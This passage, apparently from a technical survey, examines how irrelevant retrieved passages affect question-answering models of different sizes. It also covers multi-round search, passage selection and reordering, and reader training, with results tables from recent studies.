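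Within the Qwen3 family, distractors hurt small models more, whether the loss is measured in points or as a share of the score. Increasing the size from 4 to 32 billion parameters added 4.3 points when the models had only the gold paragraphs and 9.4 when they also had distractors. On HotpotQA, the loss from distractors also shrinks with size, from 5.9 points at 4B to 2.8 at 32B. In the Llama comparison, by contrast, the extra size helped mainly when there were no distractors.

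The choice of dataset cannot explain the disagreement, because both experiments included HotpotQA. On that dataset, giving the models the full set of paragraphs instead of only the gold ones lowered exact match by 13.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 4.7 points for Qwen3 8B. The 8.4-point difference between these two models of the same size is larger than the difference between Llama 8B and 70B (5.2 points) or between Qwen3 4B and 32B (3.1 points). Some of it may be due to Qwen3 writing out its reasoning before answering, since the Llama models answered directly.

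How often a model writes out its reasoning also affects comparisons among the newer models. On MuSiQue, Qwen3 32B wrote no reasoning for 38.9% of the questions, and Qwen3.5 4B wrote none for 61.2%. The 4B, 8B and 14B versions of Qwen3 almost always wrote some reasoning, which makes them easier to compare. Among those three, nearly all the improvement came between 4B and 8B.

### Keeping a known answer

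Larger models seem somewhat better at keeping a correct answer when the retrieved text is false. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) measures how often corrupted search results overturn answers that a model got right in at least two of three runs without search. Requiring two correct runs excludes some lucky guesses that Pandey, who used a single run, would have counted as known.

| Smaller model | Known answers overturned | Larger model | Known answers overturned |
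|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 69.8% | Gemma 4 31B | 48.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 74.9% | GPT-OSS 120B | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 76.4% | GPT-5.4 mini | 66.0% |
| Qwen3 30B, thinking | 38.5% | Qwen3 235B, thinking | 44.1% |

The smaller model did worse in three of the four pairs, but the differences between model families were often larger. Qwen3 30B, for example, kept more of its known answers than GPT-OSS 120B did. The open models tested have at least 12 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about the smallest models.

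The effect of merely irrelevant passages depends heavily on the model. Li and colleagues tested three small models on HotpotQA, giving them either the question alone or the question with only distractor passages. With the distractors, exact match fell from 11.2% to 8.6% for Qwen3 4B and from 13.9% to 7.7% for Gemma 4 E4B, but rose from 14.5% to 15.0% for Qwen3.5 4B. These averages include questions whose answers the models did not know, so they show only the net effect of gains and losses.

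Instructions can have the same effect as forgetting. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that answered 83.7% of questions correctly without passages and under a different instruction. When told to answer only from the context and given three true but off-topic passages, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs. Because it was following its instructions, this result doesn't show that the irrelevant text confused it. A small model that follows such an instruction strictly may therefore look worse than a large one that ignores it.

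Retrieval often helps larger models less overall, mainly because they already know more. In *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026), retrieval raised Gemma 4's score on a specialist nuclear fusion test from 34.7 to 48.5, while GPT-5.4 gained much less. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) reports a similar trend in models from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, with the smallest gaining most.

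Retrieval lowers some large models' scores overall. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, reports that retrieved text lowered scores on a medical benchmark by 0.01 for a 4B model and by 0.10 for a 33B model. A larger model already knows more of the answers, so it has fewer questions on which to gain from retrieval and more on which to lose. Its net benefit can therefore be smaller even if it is no easier to distract.

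### Size, training and model generation

Increasing model size helps most among the smallest models. *Benchmarking Small Language Models and Small Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that retrieved examples made Qwen3 4B more accurate at classifying system logs but made Qwen3 1.7B less accurate. Cutting the examples from five to one did not help the 1.7B model, so too much text was probably not its main problem.

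But there is no fixed size below which retrieval stops working. Pandey suggests a threshold of about 1 billion parameters, because the 360M model answered no questions correctly when given passages. *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources* (2025) introduces models with 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters, built to answer from retrieved sources. On HotpotQA, they performed about as well as general models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

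Training can outweigh a large difference in size. Barati and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA to pick out the supporting sentences and answer the question when given the full set of paragraphs. The trained model reached an F1 of 83.3, compared with 57.2 for the 8B model and 58.6 for the 70B model without this training. The training and test questions came from the same dataset, so part of the gain may come from learning that dataset's answer style, which would not carry over to other datasets.

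Training also affects how readily a model declines to answer. *GeopoliticalQA* (2026) gave six open models the gold text for 250 questions. The small models as a group declined far more often than the larger ones, although Qwen3 8B scored highest for correctness, ahead of models as large as Llama 3.3 70B. In Pandey's experiment, refusals made up 20% of the oracle failures at 1.5B, 7% at 3B and 24% at 7B. Because this share doesn't rise or fall steadily with size, he attributes the variation to differences in instruction training.

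Model families also differ in broader tests. *Retrieval-Aware Robustness Evaluation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) finds that larger models are generally more robust, but ranks Qwen3 8B above Llama 3.1 70B, and Qwen3 14B above Qwen3 32B. The Qwen2 models that barely changed in Levy and colleagues' experiment also suggest that family matters.

The effect of a newer generation is harder to isolate. Distractors lowered Qwen3.5 4B's score on MuSiQue by 9.3 points and Qwen3 4B's by 14.5, which suggests progress at a fixed size. But Qwen3.5 could write up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning and Qwen3 only 512, and a new generation usually brings new training data and methods too. Newer models are also not always more robust. In tests by Hsia and colleagues, Llama 3 fell behind Llama 2 as k grew. The evidence that training affects robustness is therefore stronger than the evidence that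 generation does, and size alone is a poor guide to how much distractors will harm a model.

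## Searching in several rounds and reasoning for longer

A question that never mentions Missouri is a poor query for finding passages about Missouri's climate, however large the model reading the results is. A system can get around this problem by searching in several rounds, each of which consists of issuing a query and reading the results. It uses what it learns in one round to write the next query, and continues until it can answer the question.

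### The Olympics question, searched twice

The passage placing St. Louis in Missouri came eighth in the earlier ranking of nine passages for the Olympics question. A single search therefore needs k = 8 to collect all three gold passages, and the other five it returns are distractors.

Two searches with k = 2 do better. The first returns the passage on the host city and the one on Missouri's temperature. The system can then search for the state St. Louis is in. Only two of the nine passages mention St. Louis, so the second search returns the host-city passage again and the missing passage that gives the state. In total, the system reads 2 × 2 = 4 passages, counting the repeat, and no distractors.

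In all of Wikipedia, the first search would probably miss the temperature passage, and the system would need a third search that includes "Missouri". The BM25 formula shows how much the name helps. If "average" occurs in 500,000 of 21 million passages, "temperature" in 100,000 and "Missouri" in 50,000, their IDF values are about 3.7, 5.3 and 6.0. In a passage of average length, a word that occurs once adds exactly its IDF to the score. For the original question, a passage containing "average" and "temperature" once each therefore gets 9.1 from those words, whatever place or subject it is about. Adding "Missouri" to the query raises the right passage to 15.1 and leaves passages without that word at 9.1.

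If 5,000 passages contain both "average" and "temperature", the first query might need a k in the thousands to reach the right one. Three rounds with k = 3 might reach all the evidence in nine passages. A single search with k = 9 also returns nine passages, but it selects them all by the wording of the original question.

### Counting the passages

The number of passages a system reads is k times the number of queries per round times the number of rounds. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* introduces MultiSearch, which sends three queries per round and retrieves three documents for each. With a limit of four rounds, it can read 36 documents at k = 3, less any duplicates.

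The total number of passages retrieved can also be much larger than the number in the prompt at one time. Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026), in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, tested a system that retrieves ten passages per search and searches up to five times, for a maximum of 50. Before each decision, the model sees only the ten newest passages and up to two from each earlier search, at most 18 in total. The number retrieved determines much of the resources that searching uses, but the harm from distractors probably depends more on what stays in the prompt.

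### Larger k or more rounds

A larger k can replace some rounds, because a search that returns more passages is more likely to include the next fact. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *MemSearch-o1* with Qwen2.5 72B, which is much larger than the small readers discussed here. After each search, their system extracts notes about the main words of the current query and writes the final answer from these notes. The table shows F1 and the average number of reasoning rounds on 200 questions from each dataset. The "passages" columns multiply k by the number of rounds, which gives an upper estimate because the model may answer in its last round instead of searching.

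| k | 2Wiki F1 | 2Wiki rounds | 2Wiki passages | MuSiQue F1 | MuSiQue rounds | MuSiQue passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.1 | 3.43 | 3.4 | 30.3 | 3.66 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 59.9 | 3.29 | 6.6 | 33.5 | 3.35 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 66.0 | 3.13 | 9.4 | 41.6 | 3.37 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 67.5 | 2.99 | 15.0 | 42.9 | 3.38 | 16.9 |
| 10 | 65.9 | 3.05 | 30.5 | 44.1 | 3.20 | 32.0 |

On 2WikiMultihopQA, raising k from 1 to 5 reduced the number of search rounds by less than half a round but more than quadrupled the number of passages. Raising k to 10 lowered F1 by 1.6 points and slightly increased the number of rounds. On MuSiQue, F1 kept rising. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall on 2WikiMultihopQA to redundant text and the continued rise on MuSiQue to evidence spread over more passages.

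The gains up to k = 3 are large, but the changes after that could be chance, because a score near 66% on 200 questions has a standard error of about three points. In the paper's main results, the same model also has an F1 of 44.1 on MuSiQue at k = 3, compared with 41.6 in this sweep. Since 44.1 is also the sweep's score at k = 10, variation between runs could account for the whole rise after k = 3.

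The two datasets also differed in how much text there was to search. The texts average 4,887 words for 2WikiMultihopQA and 11,214 for MuSiQue, or roughly 25 and 60 of the system's 256-token passages. If the system searched only each question's own text, a search with k = 10 would return about two fifths of the passages on 2WikiMultihopQA, leaving little for later searches to find.

MultiSearch, which uses models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, does best with three queries per round and three documents per query (k = 3). The researchers suggest that the search engine returns less relevant documents beyond k = 3, but they did not test this. They also trained the system with these settings, so unless they retrained it for every other setting, it may do best here partly because it was trained on this amount of text.

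Another of their experiments gives better evidence that extra passages can hurt a search with several rounds. The table shows the 3B model's exact-match scores as the researchers added parts of the system. In the merging step, the model writes down the useful information from each round before continuing.

| Version | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Average of seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One query per round | 34.4% | 37.8% | 15.7% | 37.4% |
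| Several queries | 32.8% | 39.3% | 16.3% | 38.6% |
| Several queries and merging | 39.4% | 39.6% | 15.2% | 39.7% |
| With rewards for both in training | 41.2% | 42.0% | 18.3% | 41.6% |

On 2WikiMultihopQA, additional queries lowered accuracy unless the model also wrote a summary of what it had found. Merging then added 6.6 points, but it lowered the MuSiQue score by about a point.

### Surplus rounds

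In *MC-SEARCH*, Ning, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared the number of searches a model made with the number in a reference solution. Their 3,333 questions require an average of 3.8 hops through text and images. With one result per search, several models gained most from retrieval when they made one or two more searches than the reference. Models that made far fewer searches missed necessary evidence, and scores were much lower when models made four or more extra searches.

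Ning and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash one, three or five results per search (k). As k grew, its best scores shifted towards one or two searches fewer than the reference, so a larger k partly replaced additional rounds. But the decline after four surplus searches also became steeper. They attribute this to accumulated noise, which is consistent with the number of passages added, since four surplus searches add four results at k = 1 and twenty at k = 5.

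The pattern doesn't prove that extra searches cause the errors. A model is more likely to keep searching when it can't find the answer, so the questions it searches longest on will include many it would have got wrong anyway. Forcing a model to keep searching after it has found the evidence would help distinguish between the two explanations.

Astaraki and colleagues came closer to that test by checking whether a model had enough evidence before it stopped. Accuracy was 74.2% when the model stopped at an appropriate point, 73.2% when it kept searching despite having enough evidence, and 61.5% when it stopped too early. Extra searches may have done little harm because the system allowed only five rounds and kept only a few old passages in the prompt.

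### How errors carry forward

Each new query depends on earlier results, so one mistake can misdirect the rest of the search. For example, Olympic officials originally awarded the 1904 Games to Chicago but later moved them to St. Louis. If a system reads about the original decision and concludes that Chicago was the host, it will next search for the summer climate of Illinois. The results will match the query, agree with one another, and contain a plausible temperature. Increasing k will add more passages about Illinois, none of which will reveal the mistake.

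A simple model with invented numbers shows how this limits the value of extra rounds. A question has three hops, and each search finds the passage for its hop with probability 0.7. When a search fails, the system tries again if it detects the failure. Otherwise, it continues with the wrong entity and never recovers. The table gives the probability of finding the passages for all three hops.

| Rounds allowed | System notices every failure | System notices half of its failures |
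|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.56 |

In both columns, the first surplus round or two bring most of the gain. In the second, the probability levels off well below 1, because more rounds cannot repair a mistake the system hasn't noticed. If each search succeeds with probability r and a share u of failures goes unnoticed, the probability of eventually completing a hop is

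r / (r + (1 − r) · u)

With r = 0.7 and u = 0.5, the system would complete one hop 82% of the time and all three hops 56% of the time. If it noticed 90% of its failures (u = 0.9), it would complete all three hops 88% of the time. Better error detection can therefore help more than allowing more rounds.

Astaraki and colleagues use the term "distractor latch" for one form of unnoticed failure, in which their chemistry question-answering system kept retrieving text about a similar but wrong family of chemicals, such as benzylic compounds when the question was about phenoxyl ones. Among questions the models could not answer without retrieval, accuracy was 84.8% without a latch and 30.9% with one. The share of questions affected ranged from 11.1% for GPT-5 to 24.2% for Mistral Large.

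Even if latches caused the whole difference, those rates mean that latches lowered each model's score on these questions by about 6 to 13 points. The true effect is probably smaller, because difficult questions are more likely to produce both a latch and a wrong answer. Also, a search counts as a latch if most of the retrieved text concerns the wrong chemicals, so a search that failed for another reason could be counted too.

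A model that keeps the same entity from one query to the next may be making progress or may have latched onto a wrong entity. GPT-4o omitted the key entity of its previous partial answer from 47.2% of its second queries, and all eleven models did this less often in later rounds. Astaraki and colleagues first describe these omissions as a loss of working memory, but later interpret them as useful corrections of weak first guesses. The rate alone can't distinguish the two, because it counts dropping a wrong entity, such as Chicago, the same as dropping the right one, St. Louis.

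Long searches also accumulate text. *ZipRL* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to compress retrieved documents according to relevance, keeping detail from useful documents and only a few short sentences from weak ones. Training covered at most 20 turns, but tests ran for up to 256. The 4B and 8B models' exact-match scores were 27.9% and 34.7% higher than those of the strongest comparable agents.

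An agent can outscore others even if its later turns find nothing new. A more direct measure of what each turn adds is the share of names in its results that haven't appeared before. When that share nears zero, further searches mostly repeat old evidence, much as a larger k eventually stops adding gold passages.

### When searching beats ideal evidence

Astaraki and colleagues tested eleven large models on 1,186 chemistry questions with one to four hops. Every model did better when it searched for the evidence itself than when it was given all the gold passages and no distractors, even though extra rounds of searching can bring in distractors and carry errors forward. Average accuracy was 37.2% without passages, 69.1% with the gold passages, and 80.9% with the models' own searches.

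The researchers suggest that models reason better when evidence arrives in stages, because they can concentrate on one step and revise early guesses. The length of the gold passages is unlikely to be the main problem, since four of them contain only about 750 tokens. A more obvious difference is that the searching models wrote a partial answer after each round. GPT-4o wrote an average of 449 tokens when it searched, compared with 10 when it was given the gold passages.

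Astaraki and colleagues tested whether the extra writing explained the gain. They gave three models the gold passages again and asked them to reason step by step.

| Model | Gold passages, original prompt | Gold passages, step by step | Several searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 78.1% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.1% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 73.3% | 83.2% | 86.1% |

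Step-by-step reasoning closed 78% to 85% of the gap. Most of the apparent advantage of searching in several rounds therefore came from working through the evidence in writing, which doesn't require a second search.

The remaining three to four points may come from receiving evidence in stages. Output length does not fully explain them, because Claude without thinking wrote more in the step-by-step test than when it searched. But searching also gave the models passages outside the gold set, some of which may have stated a fact more clearly or supplied a definition missing from the gold passages. Separating the two explanations would require giving the models the same gold passages one at a time, with no others.

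Searching also makes models miss some questions they could otherwise answer, which average gains don't show. Mistral Large answered 13.8% of the questions correctly only when it searched, but it missed about 11% that it had answered correctly with the gold passages, so its net gain was 2.7 points. When they searched, the models also missed, on average, 6.7% of the questions they had answered correctly without passages.

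Llama 3.3, the smallest model whose size is given in the results, has 70 billion parameters. Its accuracy rose from 53.5% with the gold passages to 70.4% with searching, but this is weak evidence about models a tenth of its size.

### Small models need training to search

Without training for the task, small models often gain nothing from extra rounds of search. The MultiSearch comparison includes Search-o1, which prompts a model to search while it reasons. With Qwen2.5 3B, Search-o1 averaged 25.5% exact match over seven datasets, compared with 27.0% for a single search. With the 7B model, the averages were 20.6% and 30.4%. After training, MultiSearch's best versions reached 42.2% with the 3B model and 44.5% with the 7B model, though part of that gain may come from learning to answer the questions rather than learning to search.

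Ning and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads text and images, follow the same pattern. The table shows F1 when each search returns one result. The last column shows F1 after the researchers trained the model on step-by-step solutions they had checked for unnecessary steps.

| Question type | One search | Several searches, untrained | Several searches, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
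| Text only | 35.3 | 23.5 | 37.5 |
| Image first, then text | 40.3 | 26.3 | 45.7 |
| Text first, then image | 43.0 | 31.5 | 45.1 |
| Several images to compare | 37.0 | 26.1 | 38.0 |
| Separate image and text searches | 29.7 | 22.9 | 32.7 |

Letting the untrained model search repeatedly lowered F1 by 7 to 14 points. After training, the model with repeated search scored only 1 to 5 points above an untrained model with one search. The answers average 47 words, so some of that advantage could come from learning their style.

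Raising k helped the same model less than training did. Averaged over the four question types that involve images, raising k from 1 to 3 without training added 3.6 points of F1, and raising it to 5 added nothing more. The share of reference steps whose evidence the model found still rose slightly, from 14.1% at k = 1 to 15.1% at k = 3 and 16.3% at k = 5.

Small models can also search too little. In *Search, Do not Guess*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3 1.7B averaged 1.72 searches per question, while the 32B model averaged 3.02. The smaller model knows less, so it should need more searches, but it often invented an answer or failed to write the search command correctly.

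A common remedy is to train the small model on successful solutions written by a larger one. Liu and colleagues did this with the 32B model's solutions to HotpotQA questions, but the small model's searches rose only to 1.89 per question. The larger model sometimes relies on facts it remembers instead of searching, so a small model that copies it learns to skip searches for facts it doesn't know.

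The researchers therefore kept only solutions in which the larger model had looked up all its information, and discarded any that contained phrases such as "I remember". In a second method, they let the small model write its own solutions and adjusted it towards the larger model's predictions, with an instruction to search every time. The two methods raised the average number of searches to 2.47 and 2.84. The table shows F1 scores.

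| Model | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, untrained | 42.3 | 39.8 | 22.9 |
| Trained on all successful solutions | 47.9 | 44.1 | 25.4 |
| Trained only on solutions that always search | 57.6 | 58.5 | 29.2 |
| Trained on its own solutions, always searching | 56.2 | 62.9 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 58.2 | 58.1 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3 32B, untrained | 60.3 | 69.9 | 32.5 |

Filtering the solutions added 9.7 points on HotpotQA over ordinary training. The abstract reports this gain as 15.3 points, but that is the difference from the untrained model. Another language model condensed the retrieved documents before the agent read them, so the results are better evidence about deciding when to search than about a 1.7B model's ability to ignore distractors.

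Training the model to search every time also made it more tolerant of failed searches. When Liu and colleagues replaced 10% of the retrieval results with failures, scores dropped by 12.1 without this training and by 2.3 and 1.7 with it. These drops are probably percentages of the original score, because 12.1 seems too large to be in points. At 1.72 searches per question, the failures would affect at most about 17% of questions. If those questions had the average HotpotQA score of 42.3, scoring zero on all of them would lower the overall score by only about 7 points.

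A model may also notice a failed retrieval more easily than a misleading one, because getting nothing useful gives it a reason to search again, while getting a plausible temperature for Illinois may not. A model that tolerates failed searches therefore doesn't necessarily resist distractors, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes accurate search results.

They conclude that small models should always search. When the trained small models answered the 5% of queries they were most confident about from memory, their scores dropped by 4.8 and 9.0, compared with 0.3 for the 32B model. But only the small models had been trained not to answer from memory, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of size. The advice is sound for questions whose facts a small model rarely knows. It would be riskier with a poor collection, where Pandey found that retrieval made small models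 lose more answers they already knew than it helped them gain.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

The chemistry results show that writing out the steps helps a model that would otherwise answer immediately from complete evidence. Further reasoning adds less when the model already writes partial answers between searches. Turning on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking mode raised its accuracy from 68.1% to 73.3% when it was given the gold passages, but only from 84.5% to 86.1% when it searched. With search, thinking mode also increased its average output sixfold, from 715 to 4,309 tokens.

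*Lost in the Noise* found that models reasoned for longer and answered less accurately with more similar distractors, but this does not show that the extra reasoning caused the errors. Similar distractors make a question harder, and some models write more on hard questions anyway. In Astaraki and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast wrote more than twice as many tokens for hard questions as for easy ones, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B wrote less than 1.2 times as many. To test whether longer reasoning itself lowers accuracy, researchers would have to vary the reasoning limit while keeping the questions and passages the same.

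The effect probably also depends on how the model uses the extra tokens. For the Olympics question, a model that has settled on Chicago can write several paragraphs comparing temperatures in Illinois and still be wrong. A short check of which city hosted the Games would correct the error, but if the prompt doesn't contain that fact, the model needs to search again.

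## What reduces the harm without losing the evidence

Another search can supply a missing fact, but it also adds distractors to the prompt. Developers can reduce the harm by removing passages, reordering them, or training the reader model to answer correctly despite distractors. Removing passages is the riskiest option, because a filter may drop a linking passage that looks irrelevant by itself.

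### Choosing k for each question

Questions with more hops need more gold passages, so it seems natural to match the number of retrieved passages to the number of hops. Iratni and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the number of hops from the question and then retrieved that many passages, whereas the baseline retrieved five for every question. The classifier was right for 76.5% of MuSiQue questions.

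On MuSiQue, the classifier lowered exact match with every retriever. With dense retrieval, the score fell from 14.1% to 12.4%, and a perfect classifier would have reached only 12.8%. A smaller k removed distractors, but it also removed gold passages that ranked low. For the Olympics question, matching k to the number of hops would mean k = 3, which would exclude the passage placing St. Louis in Missouri because it ranked eighth.

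The result was different when the researchers simulated a perfect retriever, which ranks all the gold passages first.

| Passages supplied | Exact match |
|---|---|
| 2 | 47.5% |
| 3 | 52.0% |
| 4 | 52.3% |
| 5 | 48.1% |
| Predicted number of hops | 53.5% |
| True number of hops | 56.4% |

With perfect retrieval, using the known number of hops to set k scored 4.1 points higher than the best fixed k. The classifier also usually helped on MultiHopRAG, which has only 603 documents. Choosing k per question therefore helps with distractors when retrieval is good, but misses more of the needed evidence when it isn't.

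### Searching widely and passing on little

To avoid missing gold passages that ranked low, Iratni and colleagues went back to retrieving five passages and had a language model, Mistral-Nemo 12B, choose which ones to keep, up to the predicted number. With their strongest retrieval pipeline, exact match on MuSiQue rose from 17.7% to 19.9%. When the language model also decided how many passages to keep, the score was 17.1%, so the predicted number was useful. A perfect selector choosing from the same five passages would have reached 21.6%.

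This supports choosing the number of passages to retrieve separately from the number to give the reader. But five passages is a narrow search, and the selector was about four times as large as the reader.

Lyu and colleagues used a much larger pool, choosing three of 100 retrieved passages for each question by measuring how much each one raised the probability of the correct answer. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 55.0 on three exam benchmarks without retrieval, 63.0 with ordinary retrieval and 71.2 with the chosen passages. The last score is slightly higher than the 70.1 that Llama 3.3 70B reached without retrieval.

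This is an upper limit, since a real system doesn't have the answer. On multiple-choice questions, the method may also favor passages that make the model more likely to choose the right option without giving evidence for it. When the 8B model ranked the passages without seeing the answers, its average over all five benchmarks rose by only 0.9 points. The pool evidently contained much more useful text than the model could identify.

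A selector can also lose evidence, and how much it can afford to lose depends on how much a shorter prompt helps the reader. In the earlier invented example, the complete-evidence rate at k = 20 was 0.75 and accuracy was 0.438. Suppose a selector shortens the list and restores the reader's accuracy at k = 2, which was 0.70 with complete evidence and 0.15 without. If the selector keeps all the gold passages for a share s of the questions that had them, accuracy becomes

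A = 0.75 · s · 0.70 + (1 − 0.75 · s) · 0.15

At s = 0.9, accuracy rises to 0.521. At s = 0.7, the selector leaves accuracy unchanged, because losing evidence lowers accuracy as much as removing distractors raises it.

### Selecting passages as a set

Scoring passages one at a time can fill the top ranks with passages that repeat the same fact and miss a passage that is useful only when combined with others.

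In *Shifting from Ranking to Set Selection for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2025) have a language model read the question and 20 retrieved passages together. The model lists the information needed to answer the question, finds the passages that supply each item, and chooses a set of any size that covers the list. For the Olympics question, the list would contain the host city, its state and that state's average summer temperature. The passage on St. Louis and Missouri supplies the second item, which is a reason to keep it.

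The researchers had GPT-4o select passages for 40,000 training questions and trained Llama 3.1 8B to do the same. For comparison, they trained another copy to rank passages, also with GPT-4o's help, and kept its top five. An untrained Llama 3.1 8B answered the questions in every condition. The table shows its F1 scores.

| Passages supplied | Average number | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
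| Retriever's top five | 5 | 31.0 | 25.2 | 10.8 |
| Trained ranker's top five | 5 | 35.0 | 27.8 | 12.8 |
| Set chosen without written reasoning | 3.4 | 37.8 | 29.4 | 15.3 |
| Set chosen after listing requirements | 2.9 | 38.1 | 30.4 | 15.4 |

Set selection beat ranking by 2.5 to 3.1 points while giving the model fewer passages. Some of that gain may come from the smaller number of passages, since the ranker's top three would also contain fewer distractors than its top five. But Lee and colleagues varied the maximum number of passages and report that set selection consistently did better, so the smaller number is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

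Listing the requirements first added at most one point. It also made the selector write 317 tokens per HotpotQA question instead of 11, so the version without reasoning may be better for a system that has to respond quickly.

It is less clear that set selection recovers the bridge passages missed when each passage is scored separately. On MultiHopRAG, the trained selector had about the same recall as GPT-4o used as a ranker (0.367 versus 0.360) but higher precision (0.227 versus 0.180), so the method seems to work mainly by leaving out distractors. It also can't select a passage that isn't among the 20 candidates, which probably explains much of the low MuSiQue score.

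### Scoring what a passage adds

Song, Zhuang and Shi (2026), in *LMMR*, built the dependence between passages into the score itself. Their method first picks a relevant paragraph as an anchor. A reranker with 0.6 billion parameters then reads the question, the anchor and a candidate, and judges whether the candidate adds information that is still needed. The candidate can be a whole paragraph or a fragment of one or two sentences. The method compares up to two anchors and chooses the anchor a and candidate d with the highest value of

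s₀(q, a) + 1.2 · s(q, a, d) − R(a, d)

subject to a limit of 400 tokens. Here s₀ is the anchor's relevance to the question q, s is the reranker's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", and R is the share of the candidate's words and word pairs that already occur in the anchor. The middle term plays a similar role to V, the earlier measure of what a passage adds to a set.

One HotpotQA question asks which team Joe Buck's father broadcast for. A passage about Joe names his father, Jack Buck, and a passage about Jack's brother Bob mentions that Jack was a radio broadcaster for the St. Louis Cardinals. When a 2-billion-parameter model was given both passages in full (235 tokens), it answered "Jack Buck". When it was given the passage about Bob and only one sentence about Joe (122 tokens), it named the right team.

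The table compares F1 and average input length for that reader, Qwen3.5 2B. Query expansion, which adds terms to the query, is the main baseline. The second row shows a version of the new method that can select only whole paragraphs. In the third row, a separate program shortens those paragraphs by deleting words.

| Method | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query expansion | 58.4 | 41.1 | 26.0 | 241 to 259 |
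| Whole paragraphs only | 61.3 | 42.7 | 28.5 | 242 to 261 |
| Whole paragraphs, then shortened | 58.7 | 39.3 | 29.2 | 186 to 201 |
| Paragraphs and fragments (LMMR) | 61.5 | 43.3 | 30.6 | 178 to 189 |

On HotpotQA, the version without fragments did almost as well, so most of the gain over query expansion came from choosing better paragraphs. Fragments mattered more on MuSiQue, where they added 2.1 points. The researchers trained the reranker on only 1,600 HotpotQA questions, so the results on the other two datasets also show that it transfers to new questions. The same reranker raised HotpotQA scores by 1.9 to 3.2 F1 points for all eight readers tested, which had 0.8 to 4 billion parameters.

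Shorter extracts lose some evidence. Song and colleagues' method found the right HotpotQA sources more often than query expansion did, and the share of questions that failed because the second source was missing fell from 9.4% to 4.5%. But the share of questions with every annotated supporting sentence in the prompt also fell, from 77.9% to 73.0%. Wrong answers with the right sources but some supporting sentences missing rose from 2.6% to 9.6%. Some of the missing sentences may not have been necessary, since overall accuracy still improved.

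The method also selects at most two pieces of text, so it can't supply every gold paragraph for MuSiQue's three-hop and four-hop questions, which make up 48% of the test. Its gains on those questions must come from better partial evidence. All the candidates came from pools of 10 to 50 paragraphs, so the experiment provides little evidence about searching a large collection.

Fewer tokens didn't make the system faster either. In a test with the reader on a small Nvidia computer, the total time per question rose from 1.93 to 2.27 seconds because selecting the text took longer.

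### Moving the best passages to the ends

Reordering discards nothing, so its only risk is putting evidence in a worse place. Jin and colleagues move the highest-ranked passages to the beginning and end of the list, where readers tend to use them best. With k passages, the passage ranked i goes to position

(i + 1) / 2 if i is odd, or k + 1 − i / 2 if i is even

Reordering puts the highest-ranked passages at the start and end of the prompt, so six passages would appear in the order 1, 3, 5, 6, 4, 2. In tests with Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-Nemo 12B on two single-hop datasets, this made little difference with few passages but consistently helped with many. The tests used up to about 40 passages with Gemma and 200 with Mistral.

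By contrast, Cuconasu and colleagues found that reordering passages worked no better than shuffling them. They attribute this to the model's preferred positions strengthening distractors as well as relevant passages. With five passages, Qwen2.5 7B scored 71.7% on 1,500 single-hop questions when the best-ranked passages were in its preferred positions and 71.0% when the order was random. When the researchers moved a hard distractor to different positions among weak ones, its distracting effect was 36% to 44% near the ends of the list and 28% to 34% in the middle.

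The two findings are compatible. The top five passages probably include strong distractors as well as gold passages, but at k = 40 most low-ranked passages are barely distracting, and moving them to the middle does little harm.

The comparisons also used different baselines. Jin and colleagues compared reordering with the retriever's own ranking, which puts the best passage farthest from the question and the worst next to it. Lyu and colleagues use the reverse of that ranking as their default. In the five-passage test, the retriever's ranking was the worst order for Qwen, at 68.5%, and reversing it gave 71.3%. Some of the gain from reordering at large k may therefore come from putting a strong passage next to the question, which reversing the ranking would also do.

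For multi-hop questions, the rule can move a bridge passage to the wrong place. In the Olympics example, the passage linking St. Louis to Missouri originally ranks eighth of nine, close to the question, and the rule would move it to sixth, nearer the middle. Ordering passages after selection avoids some of this problem. When Iratni and colleagues put the passages their selector ranked most relevant at the end, exact match on MuSiQue rose only from 19.9% to 20.2%, but by then few distractors remained.

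### Training on retrieved passages

Training the reader also leaves all the evidence in the prompt. Jin and colleagues tested two methods on Gemma-2 9B, Mistral-Nemo 12B and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The first trains the model to answer correctly from a question and its retrieved passages, including distractors. The second also trains it to write a paragraph identifying the relevant passages before it answers, using examples written by Gemini 1.5 Pro.

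The training data combined Natural Questions with fact checking, dialogue and exam questions. The first method improved accuracy on all nine datasets held out of training, including HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, and accuracy generally changed less as k grew. These models usually beat versions trained to answer without retrieval, which suggests that their accuracy wasn't stable simply because they ignored the passages. Writing the relevance paragraph before the answer improved accuracy further but made the outputs longer.

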